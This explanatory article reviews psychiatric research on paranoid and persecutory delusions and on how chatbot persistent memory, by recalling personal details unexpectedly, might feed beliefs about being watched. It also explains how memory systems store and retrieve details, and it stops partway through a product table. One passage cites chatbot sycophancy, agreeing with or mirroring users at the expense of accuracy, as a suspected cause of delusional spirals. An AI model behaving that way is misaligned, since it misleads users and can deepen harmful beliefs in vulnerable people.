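# Chatbot memory and paranoid belief: how recall of personal details may feed ideas of being watched or controlled

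## What paranoid beliefs are, and why chatbot memory raised concern

Persistent memory is any chatbot feature that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. Someone who once mentioned a peanut allergy, for example, gets recipes without peanuts the next month without having to mention it again. The chatbot can also bring up a private detail that the user has forgotten sharing. Psychiatrists have worried since 2023 that chatbots could feed delusions, including delusions about spying, and persistent memory adds a new reason for concern. Very little research directly measures the effect of memory on such beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from related research on paranoia and on personalised technology, users' own accounts, and allegations in lawsuits.

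### The beliefs and their names

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". For example, a man has a delusion if he remains certain that his landlord has hidden a transmitter in his tooth after three dentists have shown him clean X-rays. This definition is useful but imperfect. Psychiatrists have traditionally looked for certainty, resistance to correction and impossible content, but Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that any of the three can be missing from a real delusion. All three also occur in superstition, religious experience and conspiracy thinking.

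Falsehood is also an unreliable test of delusion, since a husband can have a delusion that his wife is having an affair when she actually is. This matters for chatbots because those with persistent memory do store facts about their users, so someone who insists that "it keeps a file on me" is partly right. A clinician then has to ask how the person arrived at the rest of the belief and what would change their mind.

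A persecutory belief is a belief that others intend to harm the believer, such as "My neighbours are putting something in my water to make me ill." It is a persecutory delusion when the person holds it with fixed conviction against the evidence. The definition in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, as reproduced in Find-A-Code's *MB26.07 Persecutory delusion* (2026), includes mockery, cheating and conspiracy as well as attack, and the supposed victim may be someone close to the believer. "The chatbot has a record of what I told it" is not a persecutory belief, but "the company keeps that record in order to ruin me" is one because it attributes an intent to harm.

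An idea of reference is the impression that a neutral event or remark is about oneself. For example, a bus passenger may feel for a moment that two strangers laughing in front of her are laughing at her. The idea becomes a delusion of reference when it is held with fixed conviction. *100 definitions*, a glossary from the University of Szeged, gives the example of someone who believes that people on television are talking to or about them.

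Thought insertion is the experience that a thought in one's mind is not one's own, and that someone or something else put it there. For example, a student might find the words "leave the house" in her head and be certain that her neighbour sent them. Thought broadcasting is the belief that one's private thoughts are available to others, as when a commuter is sure that everyone in the train carriage knows what he is thinking. The ICD-11 groups both with other experiences of outside influence and control, in wording that Find-A-Code's *MB26.11 Thought insertion* (2025) and *MB26.10 Thought broadcasting* (2025) reproduce. The DSM-5 treats them as themes of delusion, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes. The disagreement has some substance, because thought insertion changes how thinking itself feels, whereas a person can be wrong about who is watching them without any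 such change.

An overvalued idea is an unreasonable belief that comes to dominate someone's life, although they hold it with less than delusional conviction. For example, a man might spend most evenings reading about phones that eavesdrop and keep his own in the fridge, but concede when pressed that he might be wrong. In 1913, the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers distinguished overvalued ideas from delusions differently. He held that an overvalued idea grows understandably out of a person's character and history, whereas a clinician can't understand a true delusion this way, however hard they try.

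### From everyday worry to fixed delusion

Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, place persecutory beliefs on a continuum with milder and more common experiences, such as ideas of reference and worry about what other people think. The ICD-11 defines paranoid ideation, which falls in the middle of this range, as suspicion or a belief in harassment or unfair treatment that is "not held with delusional intensity" (reproduced in Find-A-Code, *MB26.7 Paranoid ideation*, 2026). The same list has separate entries for suspiciousness, referential thinking, overvalued ideas and delusions (Find-A-Code, *MB26 Symptoms or signs involving content of thought*, 2026).

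Many people have mild forms of these beliefs. Psychologists measure ideas of reference with a questionnaire of 34 true-or-false statements, one of which is roughly "I often think people talk about me when I walk down the street". *Ideas de referencia de observación y comunicación* (Senín Calderón, Rodríguez Testal and colleagues, 2016) collects figures from earlier studies in which members of the general public agreed with about four of the 34 statements on average. *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a study of Western meditators, cites a growing body of research finding that delusion-like ideas are common among people who are not patients.

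*Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (2026) describes fears about technology that range in the same way, from realistic privacy concerns to frankly paranoid interpretations. A hypothetical user's worry about his chats illustrates this range. At the mild end, he thinks that the company stores his chats and may use them to sell him things, which is reasonable. A little further along, an odd remark from the chatbot makes him wonder whether somebody is reading his chats, but he forgets about it by the next day. Further still, he suspects that particular employees read his chats and enjoy his embarrassment, though he admits he has no proof. At the far end, he is certain that these employees have assigned an agent to destroy him, and when his sister shows him the settings page that explains where the remark came from, he believes the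 page is forged.

Bokhari and colleagues argue that clinicians need enough technical knowledge to distinguish between proportionate privacy concerns, overvalued conspiracy beliefs and fixed delusions. This is fairly demanding with a chatbot, because the clinician has to know what the product can store before judging whether a patient's account of it is far-fetched.

Nielsen and Osler, who work in the tradition of Jaspers, reject the continuum view that a delusion is a stronger form of ordinary suspicion. They think psychosis is a qualitatively different state, in which a person loses touch with the world they share with others and no longer sees how odd their own view has become. They do allow that symptoms and conviction sometimes build up gradually. If the continuum view is right, researchers can learn something about patients from an experiment in which recall makes healthy people slightly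 uneasy, but if psychosis is a different state, such an experiment may be of little use for understanding patients.

### Two kinds of reference

Delusions of reference come in two forms, and a chatbot could plausibly be part of both. In delusions of observation, people believe that others are watching them (perhaps with surveillance equipment), following them or spreading rumours about them. In delusions of communication, they believe that others are sending them messages indirectly, through such things as a hint, a gesture, the colour of a coat or an item on the news.

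Startup and Startup drew this distinction in 2005 and found that only delusions of observation were associated with persecutory belief. Bucci, Startup and colleagues (2008), in *Referential delusions of communication and reality discrimination deficits in psychosis*, add that the two kinds vary independently, so a patient may have much of one and little of the other. If the 2005 finding holds, then as a rough rule, a chatbot user who feels watched is closer to paranoia than one who feels addressed.

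A later Spanish study casts some doubt on the rule. Senín Calderón and colleagues gave the 34-statement questionnaire to 364 psychiatric patients, and two of the researchers independently sorted the statements into observation, communication and other. For the 39 patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, they compared the scores with an interviewer's rating of suspiciousness, which includes persecutory delusions. As the researchers expected, ideas of observation correlated with suspiciousness (0.50), but unexpectedly, so did ideas of communication (0.43). With only 39 patients, the margins of error are wide (0.12 to 0.75 for observation, 0.03 to 0.71 for communication), so the study cannot show that one link is stronger than the other. Ideas of observation also correlated with grandiosity (0.36). The researchers concluded that ideas of observation reflect the general severity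 of someone's delusions more than persecution in particular.

The studies measured different things, which may account for some of this. Startup and Startup classified delusions, while the Spanish team counted answers on a questionnaire about ideas of reference, many of which fall well short of delusion. The distinction still describes what people believe, but it only weakly predicts who will become paranoid. A user who thinks the chatbot is sending a private message may still develop persecutory beliefs.

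### A chatbot that forgets and a chatbot that remembers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, calls it "an enormous statistical engine predicting the next most likely word". It replies to users in fluent prose, and many of them come to treat it as a person.

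A session is a single conversation. The context is all the text the model receives when it writes an answer. It consists of the conversation so far and anything the system has added. The model can use a personal fact about the user in an answer only if that fact is in the context.

Early public chatbots began each session with no information about the user. Suppose a woman asks on Monday for cheap flights to Leeds and mentions that her sister is getting divorced there. On Thursday she opens a new session and asks for birthday present ideas. Without persistent memory, the model has no access to Monday's conversation and suggests scented candles. With persistent memory, the system may add a note about the sister to Thursday's context, and the model suggests something comforting "for your sister, after the year she's had". The woman may be touched, but she may also not remember ever mentioning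 a sister. If she doesn't, this is an unexpected recall, which is a chatbot's use of a past detail that the user did not expect it to have or does not remember sharing.

A company could keep transcripts of a user's conversations on its servers whether or not its chatbot has persistent memory. With persistent memory, the chatbot also brings up details from those conversations later, at moments the user did not choose.

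### The quarrel over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers call cases in which heavy chatbot use and delusions occur together "AI psychosis", or sometimes "ChatGPT psychosis". The term is not a recognised diagnosis. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) treat it as a popular label and give two reasons for caution: the people in the published cases mostly have delusions, without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that "psychosis" also covers, and nobody has established that the chatbot is the cause. Because the cause is not established, the paper uses "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon. Other researchers drop "psychosis" altogether. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), for example, uses "AI-associated delusions".

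Nielsen and Osler object that the label "AI psychosis" groups together conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to keep apart. Their example is a 2025 definition, from a paper led by Au Yeung, that included any psychiatric symptom that began or worsened after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, a person with an anxiety disorder who sleeps badly after a week of late-night chats has AI psychosis, even though their grasp of reality is sound. Grouping cases by what the delusion is about doesn't help either, because a conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments.

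Some researchers still use the name "AI psychosis". Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it only as a description and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it as shorthand for cases that others call AI-induced or AI-associated. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognised category would have practical benefits. It would remind doctors to ask about chatbots, let regulators log harms much as they log the side effects of drugs, and put pressure on developers to act. They also warn against building a syndrome out of anecdotes when existing diagnoses may already cover chatbot use as a trigger.

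Researchers disagree about how new this is. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, observe that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new devices into their delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues agree that delusions about technology are not new, but they think it is new for a technology to reply and help elaborate the belief.

"AI-associated delusion" is the more careful term for a delusion that began or worsened during chatbot use, because it doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the delusion or specify what part it played. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a scheme by Flathers and colleagues with four possible roles: catalyst of a new delusion, amplifier of an old one, co-author of a harmful story, or object of the delusion. When a user thinks the chatbot is spying, the chatbot is the object of the delusion and could also be an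 amplifier. Such users seem to be a minority of the known cases. Au Yeung and colleagues find that the reported delusions are more often grandiose than persecutory, with spiritual missions, conscious machines and requited love as the main themes. Conclusions from that literature should therefore be applied to paranoia with some care.

### Østergaard's warning

The psychiatric debate began when Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He explained the idea in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. Chatbots correspond so realistically that they seem to be people, and Østergaard thought that the conflict between this impression and the user's knowledge that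 they are machines might trigger psychosis in someone predisposed to it. He added that people don't fully understand how chatbots work, which leaves plenty of room for paranoid speculation.

Østergaard had no patients to describe, so the examples are invented. One patient, according to Dolan's summary of the editorial, believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. Another takes the wording of a series of answers as a personal message that they are not allowed to share. A third has spent the night working out with the chatbot how to save the planet. The first two examples match observation and communication almost exactly.

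*Chatbots and delusions*, a later editorial by Østergaard, describes the 2023 concern as "merely based on speculation" but adds that case reports have since supported it. Dolan writes that by August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had been emailing Østergaard about very long sessions in which unusual ideas became false convictions. He mainly suspected sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy. He told his university that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but he called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" and asked for experiments.

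The original warning did not involve memory. OpenAI began testing persistent memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024, six months after the editorial appeared. Østergaard's imagined patient formed the belief about the foreign agency without the chatbot recalling any personal detail; its fluency and hidden workings were enough. Since people can come to believe that a chatbot is spying without persistent memory, any case against memory has to rest on what it adds. A chatbot can now bring up a detail from the user's past in a session where the user never typed it, and a fear confided one evening can still be in its context the next day. This raises the questions of whether recall itself can look like surveillance and whether memory can carry a suspicion forward.

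## How a persecutory belief forms and takes up technology

Daniel Freeman, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oxford, developed a widely cited model of why people come to believe that others mean them harm and why that belief lasts. *Targeting Recovery in Persistent Persecutory Delusions*, a paper from Freeman's group, describes the core of a persecutory delusion as the person's belief that they are currently unsafe. Freeman developed the model long before chatbots had persistent memory, but it helps identify the points at which a chatbot's unexpected recall of a personal detail could affect such a belief.

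### From a strange moment to a threat

Suppose a man has lost his job and slept badly for two weeks. One evening he picks up his phone, which he hasn't touched for hours, and finds it warm.

The model begins with an odd or emotionally charged experience of this sort. The experience is often internal, and *Targeting Recovery* mentions hallucinations, anxious arousal with no obvious cause, and dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Technology can also cause odd experiences, and Bokhari and colleagues give device glitches and personalised content as examples. The man has both kinds of experience, since his heart was already racing when he noticed the phone.

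He then searches for a meaning. Strong emotion makes people more likely to look for a cause outside themselves, according to work by Freeman's collaborator Philippa Garety, summarised in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The man could blame his racing heart on a fortnight of bad sleep, but he connects it with the phone.

His mood and beliefs influence which explanation he reaches. Anxiety is an expectation of harm, so explanations that involve harm come to mind first. If he also thinks of himself as an easy target and of other people as malicious, "someone is listening through my phone" will seem more likely than "the phone is installing an update". The same review reproduces Freeman and Garety's list of emotions and matching delusional themes, which links anxiety and anger with persecution, and elevated mood with grandiosity. If his mood had been elevated, the man might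 have decided that the warm phone was a sign of his own importance.

Garety and colleagues argue that isolation helps maintain delusional explanations because an isolated person hears fewer ordinary ones. For example, he might not have a friend to tell him that phones often warm up while updating.

### Why the belief stays

Many people have a thought like this and soon forget it. Bokhari and colleagues report that Freeman and colleagues surveyed 1,202 people outside clinics in 2005 and found that paranoid thoughts varied continuously, with no separate paranoid group. The model therefore has to explain why some people keep the belief.

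One reason is a habit that psychologists call jumping to conclusions, which means settling on an explanation after very little evidence. The man is certain after his phone gets warm once and drops one call, so he never seriously considers the update as the cause.

Worry keeps the idea in his mind. *The effects of reducing worry in patients with persecutory delusions*, a trial protocol from the same research programme, describes worriers asking themselves a series of "what if" questions. He asks himself, "What if they heard me talking about my old boss? What if they've told my new employer?" Each question makes the danger more detailed without adding any evidence for it.

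Safety-seeking behaviour then prevents him from finding out that he is wrong. This means actions intended to prevent the feared harm, such as staying indoors or scanning the street for persecutors. The man shuts his phone in a drawer and makes private calls only from the garden. When nothing bad happens, he concludes that shutting the phone away kept him safe. Poor sleep and low self-confidence also help maintain the belief.

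The evidence is strongest for worry. The protocol cites a British survey of more than 2,000 people in which worry predicted new paranoid thinking over the following 18 months. Freeman's group also tests causes directly, by changing one at a time and checking whether the delusion changes too. *Effects of cognitive behaviour therapy for worry on persecutory delusions* describes a randomised trial of this kind, and Bokhari and colleagues conclude that therapies that reduce worry also reduce persecutory delusions. *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders* (2026) studies safety-seeking through reports that patients gave during their daily lives. These reports are weaker evidence than a trial, because people who feel more threatened on a given day will also take more precautions.

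These treatment studies involve patients who already have delusions, so they are better evidence of why a belief persists than of how it began. The early steps of the model, which an unexpected recall would set off, have less direct support.

### When ordinary things feel important

Aberrant salience offers a different account of how persecutory beliefs begin. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur used the term for attaching inappropriate significance to neutral events. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* gives the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. A person with mild psychotic-like traits might wonder whether it is a sign, while a person with active psychosis may be convinced it is a warning that someone is monitoring their email.

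Kapur attributed this to dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain mark what deserves attention. *Aberrant salience correlates with psychotic dimensions in outpatients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* describes how dopamine neurons fire at the wrong moments, irrelevant things seize the person's attention, and the person then needs to know why these things feel so important. A delusion provides an explanation. For example, someone who feels that every parked van is significant may find some relief in concluding that the vans are following them.

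Kapur's hypothesis mainly concerns why something stands out, and doesn't explain well why the conclusion is so often threatening. *Computational Psychiatry* similarly argues that the hypothesis may fit mania, in which events seem exciting, better than schizophrenia, which is often frightening. The experimental support is also mixed. In one learning task, unmedicated people in the early stages of psychosis rated irrelevant features as important, more so if their symptoms were worse, but their reaction times did not clearly show the same effect.

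Freeman's model explains the threat by anxiety and beliefs about other people. A panic attack or a real coincidence is enough to start the process, without a faulty dopamine signal. The model is compatible with the aberrant salience account, but the two have different implications for chatbots. A user with aberrant salience could find a hidden message in an ordinary recipe, whether or not the chatbot remembers anything about them. Freeman's model applies more readily to an anxious user who receives a reply that really is surprising.

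### From the air loom to *The Truman Show*

People blamed machines for their experiences long before computers existed. In 1810, John Haslam published a book about James Tilly Matthews, a patient at Bethlem Hospital in London. Fuchs, in *Being a Psycho-Machine*, calls this book the first psychiatric description of an "influencing machine", an imaginary device that patients blame for the feeling that someone else controls them.

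Matthews called his machine the air loom. It had levers, pipes, valves, batteries and gas cylinders, the most advanced technology of the time. He believed that a gang used it to act on people's brains from a distance, after impregnating them with a magnetic fluid. He thought the gang could send thoughts, which he called "brain-sayings", or stretch a victim's brain until serious ideas became ridiculous. In a 1796 letter, Matthews had already accused England's political enemies of secret "machinations". According to Fuchs, the delusion about machinery later developed from those suspicions.

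In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described Natalija, a woman of 31 who believed she was being influenced by a machine shaped like her body and filled with electric batteries. She said that when someone stuck something into the machine, she felt a stab in the same place. Tausk thought such patients came to believe in a machine in stages. Their bodies, thoughts or feelings first seemed strange, then seemed to be someone else's doing. Next they suspected a hostile power, and finally they blamed a device. These stages resemble Freeman's search for meaning, although Tausk added a Freudian theory about repressed sexuality that Fuchs dismisses as grotesque.

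Fuchs writes that before the Industrial Revolution, patients tended to explain the same experiences through magic, demons or the devil. Such explanations still occur alongside technological ones. *The content of delusions in a sample of South African Xhosa people* reports that among 105 people with schizophrenia who believed they received messages from the media, 92 named television and 32 named radio. Of the 172 people in the same sample who believed that others were plotting against them, 125 said the plot took the form of bewitchment.

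The film *The Truman Show* (1998), about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme, gave patients another explanation. In *The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), Joel Gold and Ian Gold described patients who believed they were being filmed and broadcast as entertainment. They classed the delusion as primarily persecutory. All five of their patients mentioned the film, according to Bokhari and colleagues.

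People can have delusions about a technology they have never used. Bokhari and colleagues cite reports of patients who had never used a computer but believed that the internet was involved in their persecution. The patients had presumably picked up the idea from the culture around them.

### Why machines suit these experiences

In *Delusions of technical alien control*, Hirjak and Fuchs (2010) describe three patients who felt controlled by some form of modern technology, and compare them with older cases. They argue that technology offers some patients more than a fashionable topic, and identify four properties of technology that resemble the way people with schizophrenia may experience themselves. Fuchs's essay explains each property.

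- **Concealed workings.** People see what a machine does without seeing how. Visitors to the gardens of Versailles admired moving figures that ran on hidden water pipes. Patients who feel an outside influence can't find its source either.
- **The loss of boundaries in space.** A telephone or webcam brings distant people into a private room. This resembles the feeling that someone far away is acting on one's mind.
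- **The easy production of illusions.** Screens show things that aren't there. As psychosis begins, the whole world can look staged, and some patients have touched the walls to check that they were real.
- **The reification of mental life**, which means treating thoughts and feelings as things. Computers store and move information, and some patients experience their thoughts as objects that another person can put into their heads or take out.

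Hirjak and Fuchs propose that the change in self-experience comes first and may then give rise to the technical delusion. On this view, a patient's thoughts already feel alien, and the machine is a good way to describe that feeling. Three cases and a set of historical reports can't establish this order, although Tausk's stages also suggest it. The theory concerns schizophrenia and feelings of being controlled, so it may not apply to someone who merely suspects that a company is spying on them.

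### What hospital records show

*Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000* (Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur, 2008) examined the records of 120 patients with schizophrenia on their first admission to the city's psychiatric hospital. The researchers picked ten patients at random from each ten-year period, according to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (*In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me*, 2008). Delusions of outside control and delusions with technical themes became clearly more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s.

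The psychiatrist Kurt Schneider considered a group of experiences, including thought insertion, especially typical of schizophrenia. The share of these "first-rank symptoms" in the Ljubljana records rose strikingly after his ideas spread in the 1950s. Patients may have changed, but it seems likelier that doctors began asking about the symptoms and writing them down. The same could be true of technology, since a psychiatrist who has just bought a television may be more inclined to record what a patient says about one.

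Cannon and Kramer (2012), in *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, randomly sampled 102 patients from across the decades at one state hospital. Persecutory delusions were the most common kind and became more frequent after 1950. Delusions in general reflected the events and worries of the period.

The most recent figures come from a 2025 study by Burns and colleagues, which Bokhari and colleagues summarise. Burns's team reviewed the records of 228 adults with psychosis who attended an intensive outpatient programme in the United States between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (51.7%) had delusions involving technology. Patients believed, for instance, that someone had hacked their phones or that text messages could transmit their thoughts. Some fears began with a routine event that the patient misunderstood, such as a Wi-Fi router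 resetting or an app changing its logo.

The odds that a patient had a technology delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). If 40% of patients had such delusions one year, this would mean about 43% the next. The interval is wide enough that, over seven years, the odds could have risen by anywhere from 7% to more than sixfold. The data therefore support an increase but leave its size very uncertain. They also come from a single programme, where staff may have asked about technology more often over time.

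*Nature of Persecutors and Their Behaviors in the Delusions of Schizophrenia*, a South Korean study, found no comparable change. It compared the records of 124 inpatients from 1996–2000 and 2006–2010, and there was no overall difference in who the persecutors were or what they did. The researchers suggested that ten years may be too short for a change to show. The study also examined persecutors rather than devices, so it might have missed a shift from believing that a neighbour was tapping the phone to believing that the neighbour was hacking the computer.

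### More technology in delusions, or more delusions?

These studies can't show that technology makes people ill, because all of them began with people who were already patients and recorded what their delusions were about. Suppose that 100 people in a city develop persecutory delusions each year, and that five of them blame radio waves in 1920 and thirty do in 1940. The additional 25 would previously have blamed the neighbours or the devil, so delusions about radio have become six times as common while the number of people falling ill has stayed the same.

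Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that culture shapes the content of an illness without necessarily causing it. The idea is plausible, but Bokhari and colleagues admit that it can become circular, because any new theme in delusions seems to confirm it. A stricter test would predict which themes will appear and disappear as technologies come and go, and they say nobody has done this. To find out whether a technology increases the number of people who fall ill, researchers would have to count new cases in a whole population or compare similar people with different levels of exposure.

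Case reports also make it plausible that technology helps cause delusions, though nobody can know whether the same people would have stayed well offline. *‘Internet Delusions’*, a 2005 paper by Bell and colleagues, describes four patients whose delusions involved the internet. Bell and colleagues concluded that the internet had played a specific part in causing one patient's illness, and that two others' knowledge of the internet had limited the kind of delusion they formed. The fourth patient gave up the belief after using the internet with a therapist to test it. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) recounts how one of the four, who was already having paranoid thoughts, used a search engine to investigate an ingredient on a chewing gum packet. Nitzan and colleagues later described three people with no psychiatric history who developed psychosis in connection with internet use. According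 to Bokhari and colleagues, these three were lonely or had recently suffered a loss, and had little experience with technology.

### Is fear of technology a kind of paranoia?

From Freeman's model, one might expect generally suspicious people to also be the most suspicious of technology. Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014), in *Ever-present threats from information technology*, tested this with an online survey of 181 people, 50 of whom worked in IT. They used a standard paranoia questionnaire and a new technology questionnaire with separate scores for "cyber-paranoia" and "cyber-fear".

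Among the 131 people outside IT, cyber-paranoia had essentially no correlation with general paranoia (0.01). Cyber-paranoia was higher in those who knew less about technology (−0.34) and in those who had used the internet for fewer years (−0.41). But among the IT workers, cyber-paranoia and general paranoia correlated fairly closely (0.59). Mason and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity drives these fears in most people, whereas in experts, who know what is realistic, the remaining fears reflect a suspicious character.

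The finding that cyber-paranoia is distinct depends heavily on the questions asked. Only two of the six cyber-paranoia statements involve anyone acting against the respondent personally, by accessing their details or editing their Facebook page. Others concern electromagnetic waves, terrorists, and the effect of computers on children's brains, and a trusting person could agree with all of those. The statements about phone tracking, travel cards and CCTV counted towards cyber-fear, which did correlate weakly with general paranoia outside IT (0.20). The sample was also mostly people in higher education. The study gives some reason to think that people who don't understand a product are more likely to fear it, but it didn't test whether explaining the product would help.

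### What a chatbot with memory adds

A radio broadcasts the same words to everyone. If a man believes the newsreader is talking about him, he has made the connection entirely himself, and his sister can listen to the same bulletin and hear that it doesn't mention him. Social media feeds are more personal. Some of Burns and colleagues' patients felt that platforms were reading their thoughts, and Bokhari and colleagues argue that precise recommendations can look the same to the user as targeted monitoring. But a feed usually reveals what the system has stored only indirectly, through its choice of posts and advertisements.

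Unlike older technologies, a chatbot replies to its user. Hudon and Stip add two more differences, its constant availability and its mirroring of the user's emotions, though they make no causal claim. A chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions also has all of these features.

Persistent memory lets a chatbot bring up true facts about the user. A user doesn't need aberrant salience to notice an unexpected mention of their divorce. In Freeman's terms, the odd experience that starts the search for meaning is now an event in the outside world. Since the stored facts are true, an anxious person only has to add the intent to harm to form a persecutory explanation.

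Memory also fits Hirjak and Fuchs's properties rather well. Users usually can't see how it works, and a saved memory such as "User is afraid of his brother" stores a private feeling as an entry in a database. The idea that this makes persecutory beliefs more likely is so far an inference from theory. The record studies can't settle it, since even the most recent ended in 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was still new. But the man's sister would now find it harder to reassure him, because she could read the chatbot's reply and see that it really is about him.

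## How chatbots save personal details and bring them back

A personal detail usually reaches a later answer in six steps. The user mentions it or the system infers it. The system then selects it to keep, stores it, retrieves it during a later session, places it in the context and uses it in an answer. Users can see the first and last steps fairly well, but how much they see of the steps in between depends on the product.

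### One detail from March to June

Suppose that in March, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a note to her new neighbour. "Tell him I play the cello," she types, "and ask if evenings are all right." She knows she gave the chatbot this detail because she typed it herself. If she had asked for easy cello pieces instead, the system might have inferred that she plays, and she would not have seen the inference.

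The system then estimates whether the detail could be useful later, though none of this appears on her screen. It is more likely to save a lasting fact, such as playing the cello, than the neighbour's flat number.

The system stores the detail as a saved memory that reads "User plays the cello". It may also display a short notice. In September 2024, OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that reads "Memory updated", according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The woman may miss the notice because she is busy reading the draft. She can also find the memory in the chatbot's settings if she looks there.

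In June, she opens a new session and asks what to look for in a rented flat. The system retrieves the memory because it seems relevant. Some products show part of this step. For example, when Claude searches old chats, the search appears in the conversation, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Other kinds of retrieval may not be visible to the user.

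The system then adds "User plays the cello" to the context along with her question, but her screen shows only the question. The model answers, "Look for thick walls, since you play the cello." The product may label the source of the detail, but the label can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the sources under an answer "may not show every factor" behind it. By now, the woman may have forgotten that her note to the neighbour mentioned a cello.

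The language model itself learned nothing about her between March and June. It mentions the cello in June only because the saved memory is in its context.

### Notes, profiles and old conversations

The cello example uses a list of saved memories, which is the simplest design. If the list is short, the system can add all of it to every context without searching. The user can also read the list and delete incorrect notes.

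A user profile combines details from many conversations into one summary. ChatGPT's current memory continually updates such a summary, and OpenAI says the version users can read may leave out some of what ChatGPT can use. Claude used to rewrite a similar summary every 24 hours, but for personal accounts Anthropic has replaced it with separate topics that users can open and edit one by one. Users can probably trace a chatbot's odd remark more easily to a topic called "Music" than to one sentence in a long summary.

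A system can also keep old conversations and search them when the user asks a new question. Anthropic calls its version retrieval-augmented generation, which means the system finds relevant text and adds it to the context. This design can bring back a detail that was never selected as a memory, because the system can search the whole conversation.

Some products also draw on connected accounts, such as the user's email, photos or browsing history, which may contain details that never came up in a chat.

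### How a search chooses memories

A search for matching words would not connect a question about renting a flat with a note about a cello. Systems therefore often search by meaning. A separate model converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The system compares the query vector q, which represents the new question, with the memory vector m, which represents a stored note:

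cos(q, m) = q·m / (|q||m|)

To calculate q·m, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q, and |m| is calculated the same way. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are barely related.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question about the flat has the vector q = (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. The three memories below also have vectors of length 3, so each score is q·m divided by 9.

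| Saved memory | m | q·m | cos(q, m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants to live near a park | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| User plays the cello | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 0.44 |
| User prefers short emails | (2, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The system ranks the memories by score and adds the top few to the context. If it takes two, it adds the park and the cello, even though the cello's score is mediocre, because the remaining memories scored no better. A system that always takes two will do so even when neither has much to do with the question, which is one way an irrelevant personal detail can reach an answer.

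A minimum score of 0.5 would keep the cello out. *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five commercial chatbots (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), used both rules in its own grading software, which kept facts that scored above 0.3 and otherwise fell back on the top few. The companies have not published this much detail about their memory systems, so outsiders don't know which rules they use.

### From a short list to the whole history

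OpenAI's February 2024 test used only saved memories. In September 2024, the company extended the feature to its free users and main paid plans. At that stage, the chatbot could bring back a detail in a later session only if the system had saved it as a memory.

On 13 February 2025, Google gave paying Gemini users a version that could draw on relevant past chats (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). OpenAI followed on 10 April 2025, when it let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version from 3 June.

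The April change applied to past conversations. If a user had confided in ChatGPT in 2023, before it had any persistent memory, its new answers could now reflect that conversation. Users who had learned to watch for the "Memory updated" notice would not have seen one for the 2023 conversation.

The first version of Claude's search of past chats ran only when the user asked for it and did not build a user profile, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Claude now saves details automatically during a chat. If a project deadline moves to September, for example, Claude can take that into account in the next conversation without being asked to remember it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

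In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot began using details from previous chats, as Windows Latest (2026) reported. The next month, Google started extending Gemini's memory of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe, according to 9to5Google (2026). In about two years, persistent memory had grown from a small test to a standard feature of free products.

### What four chatbots keep by default

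Jarin and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all have memory on unless the user opts out. The table covers personal accounts and is based mainly on the companies' help pages.

| Chatbot | Default | What it keeps from chats | What else it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Saved memories and a summary of relevant details | Uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail |
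| Gemini | On for past chats, off for connected apps | Information the user asks it to save, plus key details and preferences from past chats | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, and search and YouTube history |
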